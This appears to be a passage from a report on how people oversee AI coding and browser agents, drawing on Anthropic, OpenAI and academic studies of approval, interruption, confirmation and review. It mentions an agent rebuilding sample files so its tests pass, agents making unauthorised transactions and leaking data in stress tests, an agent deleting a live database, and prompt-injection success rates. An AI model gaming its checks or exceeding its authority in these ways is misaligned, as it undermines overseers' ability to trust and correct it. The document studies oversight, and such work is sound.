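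On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and about 20% of the execution decisions. This roughly fits Anthropic's summary that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it, though the summary leaves out the 30% or so of planning decisions that Claude made.

Anthropic also found that in a typical session, the person writes about four prompts and Claude takes an average of about ten actions in response to each, or roughly 40 actions in total. Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt in about 2% of sessions, and more than 500 in about one in 2,300.

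The number of actions Claude took per prompt varied with who made the decisions. Even when the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per prompt. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. The study can't establish which causes which. People may hand over the planning of long jobs, or a job may grow because nobody is holding the agent to a plan.

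People who knew more about a task got more work out of each prompt. The model rated each person's apparent expertise from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Each prompt led to about five actions in novice sessions and about 12 in expert sessions. Anthropic also measured "verified success", meaning the model judged that the person got what they wanted and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, and sessions rated intermediate or higher did so 28–33% of the time.

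So a long run of actions is not by itself a sign that the person has lost control, since the people who seemed to know most about the task set off the longest runs. But the expertise rating comes from the same transcript as the verdict on success, and someone whose session goes smoothly will probably look more expert.

### Where the count cuts across the layers

Anthropic's two categories don't line up with the four layers. The decisions and labels in the table are Anthropic's, but matching them to layers is an interpretation.

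| Decision | Anthropic's label | Nearest layer |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | Planning | Targeting |
| What counts as done | Planning | Targeting |
| Which approach to take | Planning | Monitoring |
| Which programming language to use | Execution | Monitoring, sometimes targeting |
| Which files to change | Execution | Regulating |
| Which commands to run | Execution | Regulating |
| What code to write | Execution | Regulating and tracking |

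Because "planning" covers both the goal and the approach, the same 70% figure can describe quite different divisions of control. For example, in a session with four planning decisions about the goal and six about the approach, a person who makes all four goal decisions and three approach decisions scores 70%. A person who makes three goal decisions and four approach decisions, leaving the agent to decide what counts as done, also scores 70%, despite having given up part of the targeting layer.

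The billing task shows the same problem from the execution side. One could reasonably count three planning decisions by the developer (fix the test, keep the interface, treat a passing test as done) and two by the agent (put the rounding in the helper function, then move it to a separate one). She made 60% of the planning decisions and none of the execution decisions. Running `make samples` counts as execution because it is a choice of command, even though it changed what the program treats as a correct invoice. Her score would probably also be the same whether she read and approved every edit or left the room after writing the request, because the measure records who made each decision but not who was watching.

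A count based on transcripts may also miss some of the agent's decisions, because people usually state theirs in a sentence, while an agent can write a default into the code that nobody discussed. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents Sidecar, a side panel that reads an agent's run as it happens and lists decisions the agent has made without instructions. In a test, 16 people built a web app or made a short video with and without the panel. With it, they noticed gaps in their own requests that they would otherwise have found only in the finished product. They also reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to the main task.

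The figures are also limited because Anthropic was studying its own product and used its own model to rate the sessions. It checked the ratings against automatic records where it could. For example, more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes to code. But that tests whether the model can recognise the kind of work, which is much easier than deciding whose idea something was. The ratings agreed with those of a stronger model in most sessions. Anthropic concedes that sessions may be too long and complex for people's own labels to be a reliable check.

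The study also left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. This includes Claude Code running in automated pipelines and commands that start it with a single prompt. The person who sets up such a run can't make any more decisions after the first prompt, so the 70% describes only sessions in which someone could keep talking to the agent.

### Approving less and interrupting more

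Interruptions are better evidence of watching than decisions are, because someone usually has to be paying at least some attention to interrupt. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines interruptions in Claude Code, as well as about a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, the interface other companies use to build its models into their products.

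The study found that people used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions when they were new to Claude Code and in over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between a person's prompt and the point where Claude next stops.

Anthropic's explanation is that people oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. New users check each action before it runs and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic takes as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". It concludes that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises against rules requiring people to approve every action.

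The figures fit this account, but they fit others too. One is that users shifted from refusing steps at the approval prompt to interrupting. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default (auto mode became the default only in August), so a new user could refuse a step they disliked. A user who has switched the prompts off can only interrupt, so the same person would interrupt more often without paying any more attention. Anthropic notes that the default may explain part of the change.

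Longer turns would also raise the interruption rate. If a person has a 5% chance of interrupting a turn, and turns become twice as long while the person behaves as before, the chance rises to 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), a slightly larger increase than the one in Anthropic's data. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. In the June study, experts' prompts set off more than twice as many actions as novices' did, which gives some reason to expect longer turns from experienced users. However, the study's experts were people who knew the task well, and they had not necessarily used Claude Code for a long time.

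The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The chart of auto-approval includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. To reach 750 sessions, a person had to average about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have trusted it more from the beginning, and many of those who didn't like it will have stopped using it.

The reasons people interrupt don't settle whether they were following the work either. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In the largest group (32%), people supplied missing technical context or corrections, which usually means they had followed the content of the work. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a person can often notice from how long the work is taking. Others had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%)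 or had changed their requirements (5%). These groups cover only about two-thirds of the interruptions.

Within Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. The intervention figures are per session, whereas the public ones are per turn, and the fall may reflect better models as well as more practised users. Still, it shows that more experience with an agent doesn't always go with more intervention.

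The Decoder, in its report on the study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, was sceptical that experienced users intervene much more often. Their rate of 9% is nearly double the 5% for less experienced users, but it still leaves about nine turns in ten uninterrupted. In the record of those turns, a person who watched closely and approved looks the same as one who had walked away.

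The difference hardly matters for most turns, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but it matters for the longest ones. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic's evidence therefore supports the claim that experienced users who stop approving steps continue to steer, but it can't show that they watch the runs that would be hardest to watch.

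In the API data, people seem to be less involved in harder work. Claude, judging one tool call at a time, found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users. When Anthropic checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes reported involvement when there was none. The percentages are therefore upper limits, and they don't show whether the person was approving, watching or had only written some text in the conversation.

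### When the agent stops to ask

Claude Code also stopped itself to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. These questions outnumbered interruptions and increased faster as tasks became more complex.

In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or access (12%), and get approval before acting (11%). A choice between approaches belongs to the monitoring layer, so when Claude offers one, it returns part of that layer to the person.

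But the agent decides when to hand control back to the person and which options to list. If Claude proposes three ways to fix a bug and the person picks the second, the June study's method credits the decision to only one of them, although both contributed. The agent also can't ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks.

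Developers want some of the pauses to come at other points. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. A confident agent may not ask before making such a change, so developers who want the pause have to require it in the agent's permissions.

### From five stages of supervision to seven

Thomas Sheridan's supervisory control, developed for machines such as autopilots and industrial robots, is a standard account in automation research of what a supervisor does between giving an instruction and accepting the result. It has five stages. The supervisor of a welding robot would decide which joints it should weld and within what limits (Plan), program the movements (Teach), watch it work (Monitor), and change the program or take over when it goes wrong (Intervene). Afterwards, she would use what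 happened to plan the next job better (Learn). Changing the program takes her back to the Teach stage.

A coding agent works out many of its own steps, whereas the welding robot carries out movements that somebody specified. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked whether Sheridan's stages still hold for coding agents. They recorded 19 experienced developers thinking aloud while using their usual agents for about 40 minutes on a task from their own projects. Each developer then drew a diagram of how they had supervised the agent. The researchers derived seven stages from the diagrams and recordings. The last column of the table places these stages on the four layers, which Park and colleagues don't do.

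| Stage | Sheridan's closest stage | What the developer does | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Plan and the first Teach | Writes goals, limits, success criteria and an approach | Targeting and monitoring |
| Monitor | Monitor | Watches the run and sometimes sends further prompts | Monitoring and regulating |
| Wait | None | Does something else while the agent works | None |
| Review | Part of Monitor | Inspects and tests the finished work | Targeting and monitoring |
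| Teach | Intervene and the later Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitoring and regulating |
| Manual Fix | Intervene | Corrects the code by hand | Regulating and tracking |
| Update Assets (optional) | Learn | Records lessons in files that agents will read later | Targeting, for later tasks |

The Plan stage now includes the first round of teaching, because the agent can follow a plan written in ordinary English. Developers often revised the plan several times, sometimes with an agent's help, before any work started. In Sheridan's framework, learning improves the supervisor's understanding, but these developers wrote their lessons into project files for the agent to read.

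The Wait stage is the largest departure from the older model. Participants distinguished waiting from monitoring even though the framework has no waiting stage. One used the time to plan the next piece of work, and another did other work or watched YouTube. A third said they read the agent's output for a while, went off to do something else, and stopped the run if it looked badly wrong when they returned. A person can therefore alternate between monitoring and waiting within one run, while the agent works the same way throughout.

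Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to Reddit discussions. They collected posts from three developer communities between May and August 2026, used a language model to find the threads richest in talk about supervision, and analysed 102 of them. In the first 30 threads, they marked 1,114 quotations. A third (366) concerned Review, compared with 204 for Plan and 74 for Wait. Only 73, about one in 15, concerned Monitor, the stage of watching an agent work, even though the threads were chosen for detailed talk about supervision. The counts reflect what people wrote about, and reviewing may give them more to complain about or advise on than watching does.

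The study has weaknesses that bear on its list of stages. The researchers introduced Sheridan's framework to the participants before they drew their diagrams, which may partly explain why some parts resemble his. This concern applies less to the Wait stage, which the participants had to add. The observed sessions were also short, while some Reddit users described leaving agents running for days.

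### Four kinds of oversight and the shortcuts developers take

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 developers what they do before, during and after an agent's run. They found four kinds of oversight work, which partly follow from how the interviewers divided up their questions. Before the run, developers configure the agent ("a priori control"), for example by listing files it must never delete or writing a description of the project for it to read. They also draft a plan with the agent and break the task into small pieces ("co-planning"). During the run, they watch the agent and step in ("real-time monitoring"). Afterward, they check and correct the finished work ("post hoc review").

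The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect the planning explains this, because small tasks on production software often finished within a minute. Those who noticed trouble tended to rely on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway also worked poorly. One developer found that a redirected agent didn't get back on track, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.

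That leaves developers relying mainly on review, which is slow. One developer said he read and approved every line because his colleagues' decisions depend on his knowing exactly how the code works. Others found it harder to follow code they hadn't written, and each correction meant reading the changes again. Developers used four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed the changes and the agent's summary for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed.

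The researchers regard these shortcuts as sensible ways to handle more material than anyone can read in full. But the billing task shows how they can fail together. The agent dropped its plan when the refund test broke, so the plan no longer described the work. All the tests passed, partly because the agent had rebuilt the samples some of them compared against. A developer skimming the changes might take 40 updated sample files for routine housekeeping. If she didn't know the invoice rules, she would also have little reason to doubt the agent's summary.

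The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents mostly handled shorter tasks than many do now, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. These conditions probably made it easier for the developers not to watch the agent in real time, so the study is a poor guide to what people do during an hour-long run.

### Who holds the monitoring layer during a run

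Studies differ on how many people watch their agents work. More than half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said that they watched. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who use agents daily at a large technology company, and found that ten often watched and 11 switched to other work while they waited. At least nine therefore did both, which a yes-or-no question about watching would miss. Many found the agents' running output hard to read and saw little in it to act on. One had caught an agent looking in the wrong folder, but another regularly missed the end of a run while waiting for it.

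Sheridan's Monitor stage is narrower than ECOM's monitoring layer, which also includes making the plan and changing it when circumstances change. We can identify who holds that layer during a run by asking again who sets the reference, who sees the feedback and who can change the action. A developer in the Monitor stage who can follow the agent's output shares the layer with the agent, because both can see that the plan is failing and either can change it. If she can't make sense of the output, she can do little beyond stopping the run.

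In the Wait stage, the developer has set the reference by writing the plan, and she can still stop the agent. But she sees no feedback, so the agent alone compares the work with the plan and decides whether to change the plan. The agent holds the monitoring layer until someone looks, whether or not anyone intended that. A developer who alternates between reading and waiting monitors only intermittently, and the agent may change the plan several times between her glances.

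Some developers fill the gap with software. In the Reddit threads, Park and colleagues found people who set a second agent to notice when the first got stuck, or had one agent review another's work and send it back until it was clean. Others used hooks, small programs that the harness runs at set points. One hook ran the narrowest relevant test after every edit, so the agent learned of a failure before building on the faulty code. In all these arrangements, the developer has to decide in advance what to watch for, what should happen when a problem appears and when the corrections should stop, so a problem she didn't foresee may go unnoticed.

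Checks by an agent can also replace a person's own. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) recorded the screens of ten experienced developers who used GitHub Copilot on unfamiliar code. They counted asking the agent to check its work and running a test as separate activities. They then sorted the developers into four groups by how well their code performed and how well they could explain it. The groups that most often asked for checks spent the least time testing on their own. With only ten people, the result describes just this sample, but it is a reason not to count a request for verification as supervision by the person who made it.

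Review gives the developer the feedback she missed during the run. She can now compare the result with what she wanted, including wishes she left out of the plan. One of Park and colleagues' participants said that the agent's guesses about unstated intentions became visible only at this stage. Review puts the developer back in the targeting layer. She can also return to the monitoring layer, but only for the next run, because the agent has already carried out the plan she might have changed. Her correction starts that next run, and she may spend it waiting too.

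How much this delay matters depends on whether the developer can undo the work. Version control lets her discard a bad edit, so for most code a late check means losing some time and having to pay for another run. In the API data from February, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing those actions afterward can reveal a mistake but not undo it, so she can control them only by setting limits before the run or approving them just before they happen.

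## Agents that operate a browser or a computer for someone

Emailing a customer is ordinary for a browser agent but unusual for a coding agent. Browser agents fill in forms, buy things and write to people, often while the user is doing something else. Fortune (2026) credits Anthropic with pioneering such agents in a test version in 2024 and describes the idea as still not mainstream.

OpenAI has replaced its browser and computer agent twice since early 2025. Operator, a browser agent with its own website, became part of ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and ChatGPT Work has since replaced ChatGPT agent. MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Work Agent and New GPT-5.6 Models* (2026) compares ChatGPT Work with Anthropic's Claude Cowork because both can use a person's computer in the background. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it told users "you're always in control", since the agent would ask permission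 before consequential actions and they could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. These features mostly give users control over single steps.

### Look, click, look again

ChatGPT agent worked in a browser on a remote computer. The harness took a screenshot of the browser and sent it to the model with the user's request. The model replied with a small action, such as clicking at a certain point, typing "Chicago" or scrolling down. The harness carried out the action and took another screenshot, which showed the model whether the action had worked. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, the agent also used screenshots to adjust when it ran into errors. For example, if a calendar opened on June and the trip was in May, the agent could click the back arrow and look again.

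The four layers again apply by analogy. This clicking and checking is tracking, and the model does nearly all of it. The model usually does the regulating as well, because it chooses which box to fill in next and which search result to open. In ChatGPT Work, it also chooses whether to use a browser. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent may use a connected app instead when the app can do the task directly.

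The loop also makes it harder for ordinary software to enforce limits. A coding agent's tool call specifies the file it will edit or the command it will run, so the harness can check it against a rule. A click might open a photograph or buy a plane ticket, and its coordinates don't show which. Telling them apart requires interpreting the page, and in ChatGPT the model that does the clicking also does much of the interpreting.

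### Where the person comes back in

The table compares two versions of ChatGPT's agent with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests. The last column is an interpretation.

| Feature | ChatGPT agent, 2025 | ChatGPT's cloud browser, 2026 | Magentic-UI | Layer the person joins |
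|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Before purchases, emails and similar actions | Before bookings, payments and other commitments | Before irreversible actions | Regulating, as a gate |
| Watching | Required on sensitive sites | Optional; the task continues without the user | Optional live view | Monitoring |
| Signing in | User takes over the browser | User fills in a secure form | User can take over the browser | Tracking |
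| Taking over | At any time | When the agent gets stuck or the user asks | At any time | Regulating and tracking |

**Confirmation** works like the action approval that coding agents use, except that in ChatGPT the model has to recognise that it is about to do something consequential and then ask, whereas in Claude Code's Manual mode the harness asks the person for approval whether or not the model thinks the action matters. OpenAI trains its models to ask and gives them a written confirmation policy along with their other instructions. An earlier version of the OpenAI help page told users that, before agreeing, they should check the website and recipient, the item and reservation details, any change to the price or account, and the action itself.

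In 2025, OpenAI's agent had a "watch mode" that paused it in sensitive places, such as an email or bank account, if the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) presents this as a defence against mistakes, misuse and hostile web pages. Watch mode could detect that a user had left, but not that a user who was still there had stopped paying attention. The help page for OpenAI's newer cloud browser doesn't mention a watch mode. It says that users can close the computer while the task continues, and that the agent pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

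Signing in returns the user to the tracking layer, the lowest one, for a few seconds. In ChatGPT agent, the user took over the browser to type a password, and the system took no screenshots while she did. In the cloud browser, she types it into a separate form that passes it to the website without showing it to the model. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing. But the sign-in lasts until it expires, so by typing a password for one errand, the user also gives the agent access to that account for later ones, perhaps without noticing.

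She also controls which sites the agent may visit. By default, ChatGPT asks before it opens a new site. Under another setting, it reviews the address and asks only if the site seems unsafe. A third setting allows every site, and OpenAI advises against it. Allowing a site doesn't remove the need to confirm a purchase there.

Sometimes a website requires the person to take back control. When a reviewer for Android Authority asked ChatGPT agent to buy everything for a homemade pizza from Walmart, the shop's anti-bot check required a human to press and hold a button. The agent asked the reviewer to take over, and he completed the check in about ten seconds. Site owners therefore share control with the person and the agent, because they can require a human to act or block the agent altogether.

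The user can always stop the agent, but this only prevents actions it hasn't yet taken. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in an MIT-hosted catalogue of agents, reports that the agent could sometimes go ahead when it asked for feedback and the user didn't reply.

Magentic-UI also lets the user edit the agent's plan before it starts, for instance to have it buy tickets from a museum's own website instead of a reseller. This brings her into the monitoring layer before the agent acts on the plan. ChatGPT's users can put such instructions in the request and can interrupt the agent, but OpenAI's help pages don't describe a separate step for reviewing a plan.

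### How often the agent asks when it should

OpenAI has published figures on how often its agents ask for confirmation. The first three rows below come from the 2025 system card and the last two from the card for GPT-5.6, published in July 2026.

| Product or model | General confirmations | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o | 90.8% | Not given | Not given |
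| Operator with o3 | 92.1% | Not given | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 98% | 99% |

OpenAI warns that the 91.0% is too low, because the test was wrong in many of the cases it counted as failures. The two cards may also use different tests, so the small changes between them mean little. The drop in payments from 100% to 98% may be noise too, since Luna, a smaller model in the GPT-5.6 family, scored 100%. If the 98% is accurate, one payment in fifty would go through without the agent asking. On an errand with two payments, the chance of that happening at least once would be about 4%.

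OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a harder test. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions, confusingly similar files and complicated permissions, while leaving a safe way to finish each task. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 38.0% without the confirmation policy and 7.4% with it. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the policy lowered the rate from 6.8% to 4.3%. Because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. They do show how much Sol depended on a page of written instructions to ask before spending money, while Astra was more careful without them. The policy did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

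OpenAI also sets limits that users can't override by confirming an action. It trained ChatGPT agent to refuse some financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, even when the user clearly asks for them. The agent refused or otherwise handled these tasks correctly in 89% of test cases, compared with 98% for Operator with o3.

### Booking a trip for under $900

A model that always asked before paying would still make many decisions the user never sees. For example, a user might tell the agent, "Book me a return flight to Chicago and two nights near the conference centre, 12 to 14 May, for under $900 in total."

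| Step | Layer | Holder | What the user left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes the request | Targeting | User | |
| 2. Picks a travel site and decides to book the flight first | Monitoring | Agent; user allows access to the site | Which loyalty schemes she belongs to |
| 3. Enters the dates, corrects the month, scrolls through results | Tracking | Agent | |
| 4. Chooses a $345 fare without refunds over a $420 refundable one | Regulating in form, targeting in effect | Agent | Refund terms, departure time |
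| 5. Signs in to the travel site | Tracking | User | |
| 6. Selects one of two saved cards | Regulating in form, targeting in effect | Agent | Work or personal card |
| 7. Asks to pay $345 | Regulating | User, as a gate | |
| 8. Finds that taxes raise the hotel to $578 and switches to a prepaid rate of $508 | Monitoring | Agent | Whether free cancellation is worth going $23 over |
| 9. Asks to pay $508 | Regulating | User, as a gate | |
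| 10. Reports that the trip is booked for $853 | Targeting | User judges the result | |

The agent stays within the budget and asks before both payments. A week later the organisers cancel the conference, and the user loses $853. She would gladly have paid $923 for a hotel she could cancel, and would then have lost $578 less. But she had given a budget and said nothing about refunds, so the agent treated the budget as a fixed limit and assumed it could book a hotel without a refund.

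She could have caught this at her two confirmations only if she had known what to look for. At step 7 she sees a flight, a date and a price but not the $420 fare, so she can only approve or reject the agent's choice. Refund terms might count among the "reservation details" that OpenAI told users to check, but its list doesn't mention them or which card will be charged. If the agent picks her personal card for a work trip, she may find out when she files her expenses.

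The order of the steps also matters. By step 8 the user has already paid for the flight, so the agent can no longer save money on it to afford the better hotel rate. If the agent had taken both bookings to the payment page before paying for either, it would have found the hotel's taxes in time. The confirmation feature doesn't present this choice about the plan to the user.

The traveller could have written "refundable if possible, up to $950, on my work card" and kept those decisions for herself. OpenAI recommends this kind of detail, and the older help page warned against requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." But someone who has always booked her own trips may never have had to put her preferences into words. If she had booked this one herself, she would have noticed that one fare was non-refundable when she saw the two side by side.

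### What a web page lacks that a code project has

A programmer who leaves something out of a request can still catch the resulting mistake in the tests or the diff. An agent booking a trip can verify that the price, $853, is less than $900, but no program checks whether this is the trip the user wanted.

Instead of a diff, the user gets a final message, a set of screenshots and a description of the steps. ChatGPT agent kept screenshots in the conversation until the user deleted it. The logs that companies could use for compliance checks included the conversations but not the agent's individual actions, such as its use of the virtual computer. From those logs, an auditor could learn what an employee had asked for but could not retrace the agent's clicks.

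These actions are also harder to undo than a bad edit. Cancelling a room booking may incur a fee, and other people may already have acted on a message. The problem also arises with small purchases. AARP cites a February 2025 report by *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler that Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

Web pages can also influence the agent. Some companies design them to push visitors towards a choice, for instance by ticking a box for travel insurance in advance. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that agents are vulnerable to such manipulative designs. Pages can also contain prompt injections, and an agent that works by reading pages can't avoid reading them.

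Agents have become better at resisting these attacks. In 2025, ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant or hostile instructions in 95% of one set of browser tests but resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch sensitive data. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in a different internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems, gave attackers 15 attempts at each scenario and estimated the chance that at least one would work at 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol.

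Confirmation offers some protection here, because a web page can't click yes on the user's behalf. But the agent writes the confirmation request, and if a page has misled it about the recipient or the price, the request may repeat the error. The user has to check the request against the live page to catch this.

### How often the work is right, and who notices when it isn't

How much supervision matters depends partly on how often the agents succeed. When OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, launched in June 2026, the best system completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. In September, OpenAI reported scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores include credit for partly completed tasks, so they can't be compared with the 20.6%. They show progress between OpenAI's own models, but not how many tasks Astra completed in full.

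OpenAI also estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. Even 40 minutes is a long time to watch an agent use a computer, and people in studies of these agents say they don't want to.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three small studies of how well people check such an agent, each with 12 participants. In the first, employees of a large technology company who knew about AI agents but had never used Magentic-UI ran three tasks at once. They could use all its controls, including plan editing and takeover, and see a running description of each action. The tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

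Among attempts that didn't run out of time or break down, the person and agent together got the wrong result in one of nine on the pizza task, five of ten on the recipe task and ten of 12 on the aquarium task, or 16 of 31 overall. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, and running three at once divided people's attention, so a failure rate of about half is not typical. The results still show that people can miss many errors even when they have every means of intervening. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant read and believed it, but the cart held only two.

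Most of the wrong recipe lists, though, were wrong because the agent hadn't scrolled far enough to read the recipes in the appetiser section. A reader can find a wrong click in a log of the agent's actions, but the log has no entry for something the agent failed to do. Similarly, a log of the Chicago booking might contain every click that led to the $345 fare and nothing about the fare the agent passed over.

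Nine of the 12 participants found the descriptions, screenshots and plans too long, repetitive or hard to make sense of. The researchers therefore tried shorter presentations on a second group, who judged whether the answers from finished tasks were correct. People liked a summary organised around the task's requirements best but made the most errors with it. They made the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process, which they liked least, and a version built around citations came in between. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable, and the sensible plan had persuaded them that the steps were right too. Displays that emphasised the overall process made this worse.

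For the last study, the researchers built an interface that states the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors about two-thirds of a standard deviation faster with it. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 of a standard deviation), and 12 people are too few to distinguish a small benefit from none. But when they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85 of a standard deviation).

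The researchers also noticed that people's idea of a correct result changed as the agent worked. One participant spotted an error in the recipe task and decided it was acceptable. This fits the Chicago example, in which the user would have discovered what she wanted by looking at the options, so someone would still need to look at the results even if the agent were more accurate.

Watching an agent live is difficult because the person has to follow both the web page and the panel where the agent explains itself. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants struggled to keep up with both, and some gave up on one. Another participant had left off the previews that mark the agent's actions on the page, and didn't notice that the agent had put four croissants in the cart.

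People may not realise how little they are checking. In interviews and observations with 12 people about their everyday use of AI, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that they were often unaware of their lapses in oversight. Experience of failure seems to help a little. In the user study for *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), participants who had experienced a given kind of failure rated it as more noticeable than those who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. These ratings, however, don't measure who would actually notice a failure.

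Preventing errors matters more if people catch few of them once they occur. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents. In that comparison, the choice of method affected how many problematic actions people faced more than how well they corrected them. This favours deciding in advance what the agent may do over relying on the user to spot trouble on the screen.

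*Babysitting AI Agents* proposes grouping an agent's actions under the goals and subgoals they serve, and alerting the user when the terms of the task change, so that she doesn't have to read a list of clicks in order. In the Chicago booking, such an interface would not interrupt the user while the agent corrected the month, but would interrupt her at step 8 with the question, "Free cancellation now costs $23 more than your limit. Keep the limit or the cancellation?"

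## Two software projects directed mainly by goals and tests

When agents write a large program, they produce more code than anyone has time to read, so a person can't check the program by reading all of it. Two projects from 2026 came close to having a person set the goals and agents do everything else, though both people did a good deal more than set goals. In one, an operator with no formal training in software engineering had coding agents build the software for a healthcare practice. In the other, one engineer used agents to translate a widely used program into another programming language in 11 days.

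### An operator who couldn't review the code

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, studied how the operator kept control of the healthcare platform. The platform handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking support, and runs access control, backups and audits in the background. They interviewed her in June and August 2026 and checked her answers, where they could, against six months of project records, including decision logs and incident reports.

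She developed her way of working by trial and error. She describes a feature, the coding agent proposes an approach, and she accepts or revises it before the agent writes any code. Once the change passes the project's tests, a separate agent that hasn't seen the first agent's conversation reviews it. She then tries the change in staging, a private copy of the platform. Nothing reaches production, the version the practice uses, until she approves it. The agents have no access to production data, which guards against accidents like the one in which a coding agent deleted a live database.

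For difficult decisions, she asks models from several companies the same question. Each model answers without seeing the others' replies and gives its reasons and the risks. Unlike an ordinary permission prompt, this shows her alternatives. She may not be able to judge the technical merits of any one answer, but she can see where the answers disagree.

Ferris and Bonilla found that she had delegated the coding and much of the technical review but kept authority over anything with lasting effects. Agents could propose code, report problems and suggest lessons for the rulebook that the coding agent re-reads at the start of each session. She decided which lessons to add and which changes went into production.

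In terms of the four layers, which Ferris and Bonilla don't use, the operator controlled targeting and shared monitoring, since she approved plans, tried out the results and commissioned wider audits. The agents handled regulating and tracking, and she couldn't have taken over either. The developer in the invoice example could type the correct line herself when the agent went wrong, but the operator could only reject the work or ask for another attempt.

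### Checks that gave false reassurance

The operator could verify for herself only what showed on a screen. She could open a scheduling page in staging and see whether it did what she wanted, but she couldn't see whether a backup was usable or an audit had covered everything, so she relied on other software to check. The clearest failures Ferris and Bonilla found were in the parts of the platform she couldn't see.

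| Check | What it did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Backup monitors | Confirmed that intermediate steps had happened | Didn't establish that a usable backup existed |
| An audit | Stopped running | Produced no failure, so nothing drew attention to it |
| A report on other checks | Calculated the pass rate from the checks that returned results | Left out the checks that returned nothing |
| A monitor with automatic repair | Treated legitimate long-running work as a failure | Repeatedly tried to repair it and disrupted operations |

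An example with invented numbers illustrates the third failure. Suppose a platform has 50 checks, five don't run, and 44 of the other 45 pass. The report shows a 98% pass rate, although only 88% of all the checks passed. If ten more checks that would have passed also stop running, the report still shows 97%.

The monitor with automatic repair did the most damage because it could start a repair without the operator's approval, which code changes required. In the other three cases, a false reading left her believing that things were fine, but here it triggered a repair that caused the trouble.

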